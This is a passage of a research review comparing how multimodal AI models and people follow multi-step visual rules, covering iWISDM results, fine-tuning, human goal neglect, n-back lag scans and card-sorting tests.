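| Category, medium | 54.0% | 57.3% | 66.7% | 96.7% | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Category, high | 39.3% | 45.3% | 52.3% | 83.7% | 81.7% | 86.3% |

When Qwen-7B had to say where an object was, it was right 33% of the time from the picture, barely above the 25% expected by chance, and 73% of the time from its own description of the picture. Everything in that description came from the picture, so the model's image processing had captured the location in many of the trials it got wrong. The model didn't use that information when it answered directly. Across the location tasks, excluding attention, using its own descriptions raised the model's scores by an average of 18.3 points, compared with 3.5 points on category tasks.

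When GPT-4o worked from its own descriptions, it scored 93.3% on low-level location rules, compared with 92.5% for people. This removed the only human lead over GPT-4o on the combined tasks that was too large to be sampling error. People still led on spatial attention, 98.8% to 91.3%.

Correct descriptions remove the need for perception, so any remaining errors come from reading, memory or applying the rule. GPT-4o made almost no such errors at the low and medium levels. It got all 150 low-level trials right for both kinds of rule, so a failure to understand "or" does not explain its 66.0% on low-level location rules with pictures.

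Qwen-7B, by contrast, scored only 68.7% on low-level location rules even with perfect descriptions. A model that worked out the answer in 37% of trials and guessed in the rest would get that score. At the medium level, the equivalent figure is 20%. On spatial attention, Qwen-7B did worse with correct descriptions than with its own. Weng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is bringing visual information into the reasoning, rather than the language model's reasoning ability or perception alone. That fits the results for GPT-4o, and for Qwen-7B on the simple location tasks, but on the combined tasks Qwen-7B had trouble with the rules themselves.

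Describing the pictures also lowered some scores. GPT-4o fell from 96.7% to 89.3% on medium-level category rules, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen lost 5 to 11 points on the three combined category tasks, though it gained 24 to 31 points on the location ones. The losses may occur because a description commits the model to a single word. If the model calls a couch a chair in one frame and a couch in the next, the descriptions don't match, whereas comparing the pictures directly might have shown the resemblance.

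When the descriptions stated every category correctly, GPT-4o scored 91.0% on category perception, compared with 100% on location. A model that can copy a position from a sentence should also be able to copy a category, so some of the missing nine points may come from errors in the questions, the answer key or the way the second language model extracted answers. The same errors may affect the category scores with pictures.

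### Why descriptions help

Weng and colleagues blame the models' written reasoning. They argue that the models do not write down where things are unless prompted, so the later steps lack that information. On this view, allowing written reasoning helps little unless the models record the facts needed to apply the rule.

Some of the gain in the description trials may come from the prompts. The prompt printed for those trials ends by telling the model to think step by step. The only picture prompt printed in the appendix is a fine-tuning example, which ends with a request for the answer. According to the paper, the picture trials also encouraged written reasoning, but the encouragement may have been weaker. The model also described each picture in a separate conversation, where the prompt requested exactly the two properties that the rules use, location and category. A fairer comparison would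 have the model list both properties for every object in the picture trials before answering.

A further version kept the pictures and put the model's own description after each one. Qwen-7B's score on location perception rose from 44.3% to 54.5%, far less than the 73.0% it reached without pictures, and its score on category perception fell by six points. The descriptions were the same in both versions, so the images must have reduced their benefit. Weng and colleagues suspect interference or limited attention (the weight the model gives to different parts of its input).

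*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) measured this weight while models reasoned in writing. The share on the visual tokens fell steadily as the text grew longer, until it was negligible. Showing the image again at intervals, or inserting a sentence such as "I have to look back", raised the share immediately and improved the models' reasoning. This may be why a written description helps, since it puts the visual facts into words, which the model continues to use. It doesn't explain why adding the pictures to the descriptions made results worse.

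*VisGym* (2026), a collection of multi-step environments for testing multimodal models, also found that models did much worse on several symbolic tasks when these were presented as pictures rather than text. Replacing pictures with written descriptions does not always help, however. On standard benchmarks, *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) found that models did slightly worse from their own descriptions than from the images, by 0.1 to 3.4 points. The iWISDM pictures are unusually easy to describe, because only two properties of each object matter and it is clear which two before the model writes its description. A wiring diagram would be harder, because the description would have to include whatever details a later question might require.

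### Training on the rules

Weng and colleagues also tried to correct the weakness by fine-tuning Qwen-7B, or continuing its training on new examples, with 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 trials generated from separate random rules. The training rewarded only the correct final answer, so the model probably learned to answer without written reasoning. The researchers left the vision encoder unchanged and adjusted the language model and the component that connects the two.

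After training on 100,000 trials, location perception rose from 44.3% to 78.7%, although the training rules were combined. Spatial attention rose from 57.5% to 75.4%, below the 82.1% it reached after only 1,000 trials. On the combined tasks, the largest gains came at the high level, where the score for location rules rose from 29.3% to 73.7%.

Medium-level accuracy hardly changed, with location rules going from 49.3% to 54.0%. If the model had learned to evaluate conditions and follow the correct half of a rule, it should have improved there as well. The short answer lists could explain the high-level score of 73.7%. A model that learned to report one object's position when the options were positions, and to guess when they were "true" and "false", would score 75% if the high-level trials were split evenly between the two kinds. The paper doesn't report the two kinds separately for the fine-tuned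 model, so this is a conjecture, but the score is poor evidence that the model follows high-level rules.

Little of the improvement carried over to other tests. On MMBench, a broad set of questions about images, the model went from 82.9% to 83.3% after the largest round of training. On MMMU-Pro, which draws on university subjects, it went from 34.4% to 34.9%, and the two smaller rounds left it slightly worse than before. Weng and colleagues point out that models that score high on their tasks also tend to score high on MMMU-Pro. But larger and better-trained models do well on most tests, so such a correlation can exist even if training on one test does nothing for the other, which is roughly what happened with the fine-tuning.

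They expect reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the successful ones, to carry over better. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) compared it with fine-tuning on examples in four simulated environments. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 13% to 80%. In all four environments, it also improved answers to visual questions more than fine-tuning did. But those questions were about the training environments, so the result supports only part of the prediction.

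### A 2026 model on new tasks from the same generator

In *Pixels over Symbols*, a newer comparison from the same laboratory, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) used the generator to build 12 tasks with objects on natural backgrounds such as beaches and forests. They recruited 20 people for each task through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for piecework. Some tasks interleave two comparisons. Others contain a condition: if the first two objects belong to the same category, compare the identity of the second and third, and otherwise compare their positions.

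Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged category, identity and position more accurately than people did, although its lead on identity was negligible (82.1% to 81.4%). Position had been the hardest feature for nearly all the 2024 models.

Bai and colleagues also excluded participants from the human baseline if they scored below 65%, or below 60% on the hardest task, where only 16% of recruits reached the usual threshold. This filter removes people who clicked at random, but also people who tried and found the task too hard. It can only raise the human average, so Gemini's lead would have been larger if everyone who took part had been counted.

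Other conditions favoured Gemini. People saw each picture for a fixed time and then had to remember it, while Gemini kept every earlier picture in its input. Gemini also received an instruction with every frame, such as "Compare POSITION with the FIRST image", which people got only during practice. In the interleaved tasks, this instruction specified which picture to compare and on what property, so Gemini had much less to work out itself. If Gemini's reply was not exactly one of the two permitted letters, the researchers reran the trial until it was.

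Bai and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models fail on the same trials as people. Despite their accuracy, the multimodal models matched the human pattern of errors less closely than most of the small networks that the team had trained on the tasks from images did. Gemini may therefore still fail trials that look easy to people, despite its lead in accuracy.

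## How reliably people follow multi-step visual instructions

In the 2024 iWISDM experiment, people made mistakes even with the rule and all the pictures in front of them. Such mistakes can come from goal neglect, which psychologists have studied for decades. People showing goal neglect understand an instruction and can state it correctly, but still disregard it. Biondo (2018), in *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure*, traces the term to a 1996 paper by the Cambridge psychologist John Duncan and colleagues. Neurologists had already seen the behavior in patients with frontal lobe damage. A patient who had agreed to raise a hand when a light came on might say "I must raise my hand!" without raising it.

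### Letters, digits and a cue to switch sides

Duncan's group studied the error in healthy people with a task that shows pairs of letters or digits side by side on a screen, at a rate of one pair every 0.4 seconds. Duncan, in *The central executive component of working memory*, a report from around the end of 1991, describes an experiment in which 90 adults aged 29 to 47 had to follow three rules:

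- Read the letters aloud and ignore the digits.
- Read only from the side named at the start, by the words "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT".
- After the tenth of the 13 pairs, look for a plus or minus sign, which appears for a fifth of a second. Plus means read from the right for the rest of the trial, and minus means read from the left.

In the report's sample trial, the participant starts on the right. The letter pairs before the sign are XE, BC, HA, LQ and TM, so the correct response is "E, C, A, Q, M". The pairs after it are NF and RY. If the sign is a minus, the participant should finish with "N, R", and someone who ignores it will say "F, Y".

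The sign calls for a switch in only half of the trials, so someone who never switches reads all seven letters correctly in half of the trials and five of seven in the rest. Their partial score is 86% and their strict score is 50%.

Duncan divided the first 12 trials into groups of four and counted a group as passed if the person got at least one switch trial and one non-switch trial right. Of the 90 people, 73 passed two or three groups, two passed one, and 15 passed none. All 15 were ignoring the sign, which is called rule drift when models do it, and 14 of them stayed on the side where they had started.

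The 15 people who failed to follow the sign had not forgotten the rule, since all of them could still state it after the 12 trials. Before the scored trials, the experimenter had asked everyone what the two signs meant and repeated the rule until they answered correctly. A sheet of paper marked MINUS lay on the left of the table throughout, and one marked PLUS lay on the right. Seven of the 15 started to follow the sign after the experimenter drew their attention to it again, and completed the rest of the task correctly, so the task was not too fast for them. In a later group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, everyone who had been failing managed the task after the experimenter began pointing out each mistake.

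Without help, people who had failed the first two groups of trials had only a 6% chance of passing the third, while those who had passed a group very rarely failed a later one. An average over all 90 would hide this split between people who used the rule reliably and people who did not use it at all.

Neglect was closely related to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which Duncan measured with a standard test of visual puzzles. People who scored more than one standard deviation below the population average almost always ignored the sign, and nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above it did. Few of the 90 people were at either extreme, so the overall correlation was only 0.38. It was 0.54 in the older group and 0.56 in a further experiment with 38 people.

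### The amount of instruction and the load of the moment

An obvious explanation is that people have too much to do at once. *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014) describes a 2008 study in which Duncan's group tested this. Participants saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. They had to press a key on the side of the larger digit if the shapes matched in colour or in form, but not both, and otherwise do nothing. Half of the participants also learned and practised adding up digits shown without shapes, and were then told that no such trials would come.

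Both halves then did the same trials, but the people who had learned the extra rule were much more likely to neglect part of the instruction. They often pressed a key when the shapes matched in both respects. The load during the trials therefore cannot explain the difference. Duncan's group proposed that people build a "task model" from everything they are told, and that the parts compete for limited room in it.

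People often neglect parts of even moderately long instructions. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, taught 88 adults five rules for pictures of animals and five for coloured shapes, and checked that they knew all ten before starting. With about two seconds per picture, people responded correctly 56.2% of the time on average. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if someone got fewer than a quarter of its trials right, and 28% of rules were neglected. In 65% of those cases, the person could still state the rule afterwards.

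Bhandari and Duncan removed the time pressure by giving people up to 20 seconds per response on a touch screen. One of their sub-tasks shows four pictures of vehicles, two on each side. A minus sign in the centre means "use the left side" and a plus sign means "use the right". The participant has to find the motorbike on that side and touch the lower-case letter below it, unless there is a dot under the letter, as in one trial in four, when they have to touch the dot instead. Every task mixed two such sub-tasks, for instance vehicles and books. Either could also appear in a simple form with a single picture, where participants only had to choose between the letter and the dot or its equivalent.

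This design keeps the total amount of instruction constant while moving the extra rules from one sub-task to the other. On trials with an exception, such as the dot, people chose the right response 92.4% of the time when the extra rules belonged to the other sub-task, and 82.8% of the time when they belonged to the same one. So people are most likely to miss an exception when it comes at the end of a long chain of decisions, and the length of that chain matters more than the total amount of instruction. As in 2008, the amount people had to process during a trial mattered little, since those who had learned the long version did about as badly when the screen had only one picture.

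The order of the instructions made no detectable difference. Half of the 48 people in the second experiment heard all the rules for one sub-task and then all the rules for the other. The rest heard them step by step, with both sub-tasks mixed together, and made about as many errors. With 24 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a small benefit, but it does not support the idea that regrouping instructions prevents neglect.

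Biondo later tested extra instructions in a new task. The added complexity appeared to increase neglect only when it was closely tied to the event people had to respond to. This finding fits Bhandari and Duncan's result better than the original claim that every added rule increases neglect.

People got each of the two earlier decisions (which side, which vehicle) right about 98% of the time. If errors were independent, they would have made all three decisions correctly in about 80% of the trials with an exception. This estimate is slightly high, because Bhandari and Duncan left out the cases in which misremembered rules explained a major failure. They chose participants aged 38 to 69, partly to include enough people with low fluid intelligence scores.

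### Error rates at work

People in laboratory studies follow new and arbitrary rules, while people at work follow procedures they have used many times. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is a written list of points that staff confirm aloud around an operation. According to *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist*, hospital staff in China complied with 87% of the 17 items that the health ministry had kept in its own version. In 54% of cases, they discussed the five items that the ministry had dropped. Staff who skipped an item presumably understood it. The difference suggests that compliance depends partly on which steps an institution insists on. A test of ability does not measure this kind of unreliability.

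Errors were much rarer where staff took more care. In *Impact of a Bundle of Interventions*, a clinical pharmacist watched the preparation of 262 doses of injectable drugs in an intensive care unit for newborns and children. There were 11 errors in 1,413 opportunities, or 0.78%. No dose had more than one error, so 4.2% of doses had an error. In the terms used for models, the partial score was 99.2% and the strict score 95.8%. The hospital had taken measures to reduce such errors, and an observer was present, so errors may well be more common in less closely supervised work.

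### Which people, and under what conditions

Given this range, "as reliable as people" has no fixed meaning, and most tests of multimodal models do little to define it. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, examined 101 reports that introduced tests made up of questions about images. Of these, 52 included no human score, and another 28 included one but didn't give the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit for the human participants.

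They then measured how much such details matter, using two-option versions of 960 questions from ten existing tests. People got 66.9% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On the same images and questions, 13 of 20 models beat the lower score, but only six beat the higher one.

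Kang and colleagues recommend the second arrangement as the standard because it is closest to how models receive a question. They also recommend giving people and models the same answer options and letting people zoom in where small details matter. By that standard, the 2024 iWISDM comparison was fairer than the 2026 one, in which people had to remember the pictures.

The choice between an average person and an expert as the human baseline depends on who would otherwise do the work. An ordinary customer would follow a furniture manual, while trained staff would prepare drugs. Duncan's results show how strongly this choice can affect the human score. In a sample of people with high fluid intelligence, as many university samples are, almost nobody would ignore the plus and minus signs.

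Results from small samples depend heavily on luck. Suppose one person in six neglects some rule, as in Duncan's group of 90. A random sample of six people, the number in the 2024 iWISDM test, would then have a one-in-three chance of including nobody who neglects the rule and about a one-in-four chance of including two or more who do. With eight people, as in the 2025 retest, the chance of including none is still 23%. Giving each person more trials does not help, because someone who neglects a rule tends to do so on every trial.

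The pass rate also depends on how many attempts people get. In Duncan's experiment, 67% of people passed the first group of four trials, and 83% had passed at least one group by the end of the third. Feedback raised the pass rate further. A person's first attempt is best compared with the performance of a model that has seen no solved examples, and a practised person's attempt with that of a model that has seen some. Consistency is harder to measure in people than in models, because people may remember their previous answer.

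None of these experiments compared rested people with tired ones. The closest result is Biondo's finding that when people had practised a task for longer and the events that required a different response were rare, they made more errors, and more of the errors came late in the task. A ten-minute test may therefore overstate how reliable people are when their job is to watch for a rare exception all afternoon.

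Notes help if people use them. *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* found that making a written aid available reduced the share of critical steps that teams got wrong or left out by nine percentage points. Teams that used the aid failed on 43% of the steps, compared with 60% for teams without it, though the teams that chose to use it may have been more careful to begin with. Duncan's participants had the meaning of the signs on the table in front of them, and 15 of them still ignored it. A model has the instruction in its input throughout, so the closest human comparison is with people who can see the instruction as they work. Under the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, evaluators should describe what resources people had during the test, which would include any instructions they could see.

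### A comparison with 430 people

*Humans Outperform Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) in Non-Verbal Tests* (Lesigang and Pietschnig, 2026) used a far larger human sample than the iWISDM studies. Between February and April 2026, 430 people took one or more of five tests online, and ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3 took the same tests with nearly identical instructions. In the two mental rotation tests, people and models judged whether one cube, or one figure made of blocks, could be a rotated version of another. In the other three tests, they worked out which pattern was missing from a three-by-three grid.

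| Test (maximum score) | Number of people | Average person | ChatGPT-5 | ChatGPT-5, best prompts combined | Gemini 3 | Gemini 3, best prompts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, one colour per face (24) | 187 | 23.2 | 14 | 11 | 24 | 24 |
| Cubes, two colours per face (24) | 153 | 21.9 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 18 |
| Block figures (24) | 175 | 22.6 | 13 | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Black-and-white grids (20) | 121 | 12.3 | 2 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
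| Coloured grids (20) | 202 | 18.3 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Grids with self-assembled answers (28) | 91 | 19.6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The combined prompts included whatever had raised a model's score on that test, such as starting a new chat for each question or asking the model to think step by step. Guessing would get about 12 points on each of the first three tests, so ChatGPT-5 showed little sign that it could rotate the cubes. People scored much higher than the models on most tests, but Gemini 3 made no mistakes on the simpler cubes and nearly matched the average person on two of the grid tests. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

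Most of the model scores come from a single run, so small gains from a new prompt may be chance. Someone guessing on 24 yes-or-no questions will often score two or three points above or below 12. The human averages are much more precise, with a 95% range of less than one point either way on the black-and-white grids. The human sample was also large enough for Lesigang and Pietschnig to estimate where a model would rank among people. ChatGPT-5's 13 points on those grids put it at the 55th percentile.

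The sample was large but not necessarily representative. The researchers recruited people through chat groups, flyers and word of mouth, and offered feedback on their results as the incentive. Most had at least finished secondary school, and Lesigang and Pietschnig think it plausible that the participants were better at such tests than the general population. Each question also had a time limit, which was 30 seconds for rotations and up to two and a half minutes for grids.

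The study tests visual reasoning more than instruction following. The instruction is a single short question, such as which option is correct, and the difficulty is discovering an unstated rule, so a model could fail every grid without disobeying an instruction. In iWISDM and in Duncan's experiments, the rule is given and the difficulty is carrying it out.

The models' results on grids with several rules are still relevant to instructions with many parts. Lesigang and Pietschnig gave the models, but not the people, a larger set of 220 grids for which they had to assemble the answers themselves. Both models solved 75% to 85% of the grids with one underlying rule, about a third of those with two, 4% to 8% of those with three, and none with four or five. If each rule were an independent step with an 80% chance of success, the models would have solved about half of the three-rule grids, far more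 than they did. However, grids with more rules also contained more shapes, and Lesigang and Pietschnig suspect that the models had more trouble with the pictures than with the logic.

The final variation came closer to testing adherence. The models could answer "I don't know" and were told that this was better than a wrong answer but worse than a correct one. ChatGPT-5 used the option 18 times in 140 questions. Gemini 3 never used it, even on the grids with self-assembled answers, where it got 22 of 28 wrong.

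The researchers also treated failures to follow instructions differently for models and people. If a model gave no clear answer after a reminder, they marked the question wrong, which happened 35 times, always with ChatGPT-5. If a person scored more than three standard deviations below the average, they removed that person's result because the person probably wasn't following the instructions. They removed at most seven people per test, too few to account for the large gaps in the table. But a study of adherence would include those people. Some may have been clicking at random, and others may have understood the instructions and neglected them, as Duncan's 15 did.

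## Keeping to a rule over many trials in n-back and card-sorting tests

Every iWISDM trial comes with its own rule, but many instructions must be followed over a long run of pictures, such as an instruction to compare each photograph from a production line with an earlier one. Duncan found that some people who could state a rule neglected it on trial after trial. Researchers have used two older psychological tests, n-back and card sorting, to see how well models keep to a rule.

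### Comparing each grid with an earlier one

In an n-back task, people see a series of items and say for each one whether it matches the item *n* places earlier. In 2-back, for example, they compare the fifth item with the third. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a version in which each item is a square grid with an X in one cell. The models had to say whether the X was in the same cell as *n* grids earlier.

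The grids had 3, 4, 5 or 7 cells a side, and *n* was 1, 2 or 3. For each combination, the researchers generated 50 blocks of 24 trials (a trial is one grid and the answer to it). Half of the trials in each block were matches. The first *n* grids of a block had no grid *n* places earlier to match, so the researchers instructed the models to answer "no match" to them.

Every block came in two formats, one showing the grids as images and the other as lines of text with an X among underscores. The rest of the prompt was the same, and the model had to answer with a single symbol, "m" for a match or a dash for no match. The main comparison used two related open models with 7 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5, which takes only text, and Qwen2.5-VL, which also takes images.

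### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

The hit rate is the share of matches that a model labels as matches. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that it wrongly labels as matches. A measure called d′ ("d prime") combines the two:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0 however often they say "match".

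This makes d′ less sensitive than accuracy to how cautious someone is. On an even mix of trials, a person with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 1.7 and an accuracy of 80%. A more cautious person with 50% hits and 5% false alarms has a d′ of 1.6 and an accuracy of 72.5%.

Both models did well at 1-back when the grids were given as text. When the grids were images, Qwen2.5-VL missed many matches even at 1-back, and its d′ was close to zero at 2-back and 3-back. It gave few false alarms, but only because it rarely answered "match". Liang and colleagues found the same advantage for text in two other pairs of models, a Llama pair with 8 and 11 billion parameters and a Qwen pair with 32 billion each.

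### The lag scan

A d′ of zero suggests guessing, but a model that consistently follows the wrong rule can get the same score. In this invented sequence, the instruction is 2-back:

| Grid | Position of the X | Correct answer (2-back) | Answer by the 1-back rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left | no match | no match |
| 2 | centre | no match | no match |
| 3 | top left | match | no match |
| 4 | centre | match | no match |
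| 5 | centre | no match | match |
| 6 | centre | match | match |

A model that compares each grid with the one just before it gives answers that fit the 1-back rule perfectly, but three of the six are wrong. It responds "match" to one of the three matches and one of the three non-matches, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 33% and its d′ is zero.

Liang and colleagues looked for such patterns with what they call a lag scan. For each trial, they converted the probabilities the model assigned to its two possible answers into a score that rises with the probability of "match". They then calculated how often a randomly chosen match scored higher than a randomly chosen non-match. This figure, the AUC, is 50% if the scores don't separate matches from non-matches at all.

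The scan repeats the calculation on the same scores, using the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back definitions of a match in turn. If a model is following a 2-back instruction, its scores should fit the 2-back definition best, but the scores fitted the 1-back definition best under every instruction. Under the 2-back and 3-back instructions, the AUC for the instructed rule fell towards 50%. Excessive caution can't explain this, because a cautious model that detected the matches would still score them higher than non-matches.

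The scan is good evidence of rule drift. If the program otherwise placed the X at random, the X in the 2-back task would repeat its previous position in only one trial in nine on the smallest grids and one in 49 on the largest. A model strictly following the 1-back rule would then rarely say "match", and no more often for real matches than for non-matches, much as Qwen2.5-VL did. But the largest grids would have only about two dozen such repeats in 1,200 trials, leaving a margin of error of about 12 points either way on the 1-back AUC.

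### Drift within a series, and errors without drift

The lag scan pools trials from the whole series, so it can't show whether a model starts with the right rule and then loses it. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* tracked this in text models, using series of 24 letters. The models had to write down the current letter and the letter *n* places back before judging whether they matched, so each reply showed which letter the model had used.

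In the 2-back task, Qwen 1.5 14B almost always named the previous letter instead of the one two back, even after seeing a complete solved example. Gemma 2 27B started out naming the right letter, but from about halfway through it named the previous one more often. Llama 3.1 70B was right 99% of the time at 2-back and 57% of the time at 10-back. Its 10-back accuracy was 72% when it first saw solved examples that started at 1-back and got progressively harder.

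Gemma's own errors made it drift further from the rule it was given. When the researchers filled the earlier trials with answers that followed the 1-back rule, the model became more likely to keep following that rule, despite the instruction and the solved example. Earlier correct answers influenced it less.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) removed this source of drift by filling in the correct answer to every earlier letter. The prompt also included three solved examples. Across 15 text models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, the answers best fitted a rule other than the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases. All 14 involved small models at 4-back or above.

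The models still made many mistakes, mostly on lures, which are items that match an earlier one at the wrong distance. In the 2-back series "r, t, k, r", the final "r" is a lure because it matches the letter three places back. At 2-back, the typical model responded "match" to 79% of lures that were one place off, but to only 4% of other non-matches. These errors are memory failures as defined earlier.

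At 2-back, a simple classifier using the models' internal activity told matches from lures almost perfectly, even though the models' own answers barely distinguished them. When Gong partly erased the identities of the other letters from that activity, d′ rose in 42 of 43 cases. The models' internal activity therefore encoded where the matching letter was, but their answers made little use of this information, much as Qwen-7B made little use of the locations in its own picture descriptions.

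Liang and colleagues gave only a brief instruction, so some of the drift they found might disappear if the models were also given solved examples, but they did not test this with images. Lures also affected their results. Larger grids produce fewer lures because positions recur less often, and the models generally did better on them, even though an image took up the same number of tokens at every grid size. At 1-back on the smallest grids, Qwen2.5-VL answered "no match" to almost every image in more than half of the blocks.

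### Whether misread grids explain the n-back scores

Liang and colleagues also showed the models single grids and asked for the row and column of the X. Qwen2.5-VL was right for 77% to 82% of the images, depending on grid size. Its error rate was high for such a simple picture, but it cannot explain a d′ near zero.

If a model located the X correctly 80% of the time, spread its mistakes evenly over the other cells and applied the rule perfectly, it would have about 65% hits and 4% false alarms on the smallest grids, for a d′ of about 2.1. It might do better, because a match shows the same picture twice and the model may misread it the same way both times. Qwen2.5-VL also named the position less accurately in text grids (54% to 70%), yet its n-back scores were higher with text.

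The one-symbol answers are a more serious limitation because they left the models no room to reason in writing. In the letter experiments, models were considerably more accurate when asked to recite the last *n* letters before each answer, and even the weakest models benefited. Liang and colleagues' study shows that models can lose a rule when they must answer at once. It tested only open models with up to 32 billion parameters and included no people, so it doesn't measure a gap between models and people or show what a larger model would do with room to reason.

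### Finding a rule from feedback

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which dates from the 1940s, has been run with and without written reasoning. Participants match each new card to one of four reference cards by colour, shape or number. A card with three red stars, for example, might go with one red triangle, two green stars or three yellow crosses.

Participants hear only whether each choice was correct, and have to work out from that which feature to sort by. In the usual version, the rule changes without warning after ten correct choices in a row, and the test ends after 64 cards.

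Card sorting comes closest to testing instruction-following once the participant has found the rule and must keep applying it for as long as the feedback confirms it. Failing to find the rule does not breach an instruction, just as it did not with the pattern grids that Lesigang and Pietschnig used.

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave the test to three models from 2024. The models received the cards either as images or as text descriptions, and either answered directly or reasoned in writing first. Each model took the test ten times in each of the four combinations. For comparison, 30 healthy people aged 20 to 35 took a web version. The table shows the average number of rules completed, where completing a rule means making ten correct choices in a row.

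| | Images, direct answer | Text, direct answer | Images, written reasoning | Text, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

People completed 4.7 rules on average, and five is effectively the maximum. Completing six would take 60 correct choices and leave room for only four errors, but each of the five rule changes normally causes at least one.

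All three models reached about the human level with text and written reasoning, but only Claude did with images. Whether the claim in the paper's title holds therefore depends heavily on the format, and images are the more relevant format for a multimodal model.

Written reasoning made an even larger difference than the format. Without it, no model averaged more than half a completed rule, even when given perfect descriptions of the cards. The iWISDM studies did not compare models with and without written reasoning. Although this comparison comes from a different task, it is a reason not to extend Liang and colleagues' results to models that can reason before answering.

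Hao and colleagues counted how often a participant made an error after at least five correct choices in a row, before completing the rule. With images and written reasoning, GPT-4o made 1.1 such errors per test, Gemini made 0.5, and Claude made none. People made 0.1.

Some of these lapses may come from misread cards. All three models identified every colour and shape correctly, but GPT-4o got the number of symbols wrong on 3.4% of cards and Gemini on 2.2%. If GPT-4o's misreadings were independent and it had to read two cards correctly for each choice, ten correct choices in a row under the number rule would take about 15 cards on average instead of ten. Five extra cards are too few to explain why it completed two fewer rules with images than with text, especially since colour and shape were unaffected. But Hao and colleagues suggest that a misreading can also do harm indirectly, because a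 model that is told "incorrect" treats the rule as changed and starts searching again.

### One sentence in the instruction

In their main experiment, Hao and colleagues told the models that the rule would depend on one feature and never on a combination. When they removed the sentence about combinations, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 completed rules to 2.6, GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5 and Claude's from 5.0 to 4.7. These tests used text and written reasoning, so misread pictures did not cause the drops. Without the sentence, the models had more wrong rules to consider as explanations of the feedback.

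The researchers also checked whether the models had just memorised a famous test. They replaced the cards with alien planetary systems that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons, and kept the logic the same. In this text-only version, the models again did well with written reasoning and badly without it, so their success probably didn't come mainly from familiarity with the usual cards.

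Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, ran a text version with a larger human sample of 120 people at two universities in Xi'an. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct choices than the people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well.

Li and colleagues also report that the four better models made mostly perseverative errors, which are errors from applying an old rule after it has changed, while people made more errors of other kinds. The models may not have been more rigid, because even an ideal player has to make an error to discover that the rule has changed, and that error counts as perseverative. A player who makes fewer careless mistakes will therefore have a higher share of perseverative errors. In Hao and colleagues' sample, people also made more perseverative errors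 than other errors (6.9 against 2.8 per test).

### Card sorting with newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested newer models, all of which could reason in writing, on a version of the card-sorting test in which the rule changes after five correct choices in a row. The harder variant adds background colour as a fourth possible rule and requires participants to complete eight rules. Each completed rule scores five divided by the number of cards it took, and an unfinished rule scores zero. Someone who needed six cards for every rule would average 0.83.

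The prompt told the models explicitly to stick with the same feature for as long as their answers were correct. An error after finding the rule may therefore breach an instruction. The researchers treated a rule as found after three correct choices in a row and calculated the share of later choices under that rule that were wrong. These are the results for the harder variant:

| | Score, text | Score, images | Errors after finding the rule, text | Errors after finding the rule, images |
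|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0% | 13% |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0% | 44% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.07 | 48% | 50% |

Eleven young adults averaged 0.83 with text and 0.81 with images when they could see their earlier choices and the feedback, as the models could. Without that history, they averaged 0.79 and 0.74. GPT-5 and both Gemini models sorted pictures about as well as people, but this comparison is considerably uncertain because it uses only three runs per model and eleven people.

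When sorting text descriptions of the cards, o4-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast never lost a rule once they had found it, so both could follow the instruction to stick with a feature. With images, they went wrong on about four in ten choices after finding the rule. Either they misread the cards, or working from images disrupted their use of the rule. Qwen3-VL-235B had trouble with both formats, so images alone don't explain its errors.

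Haznitrama and colleagues also added automatic notes to the prompt, listing the features the model had recently matched and whether each choice was correct. The notes tended to help with the harder image variant, but the average gain narrowly missed statistical significance.

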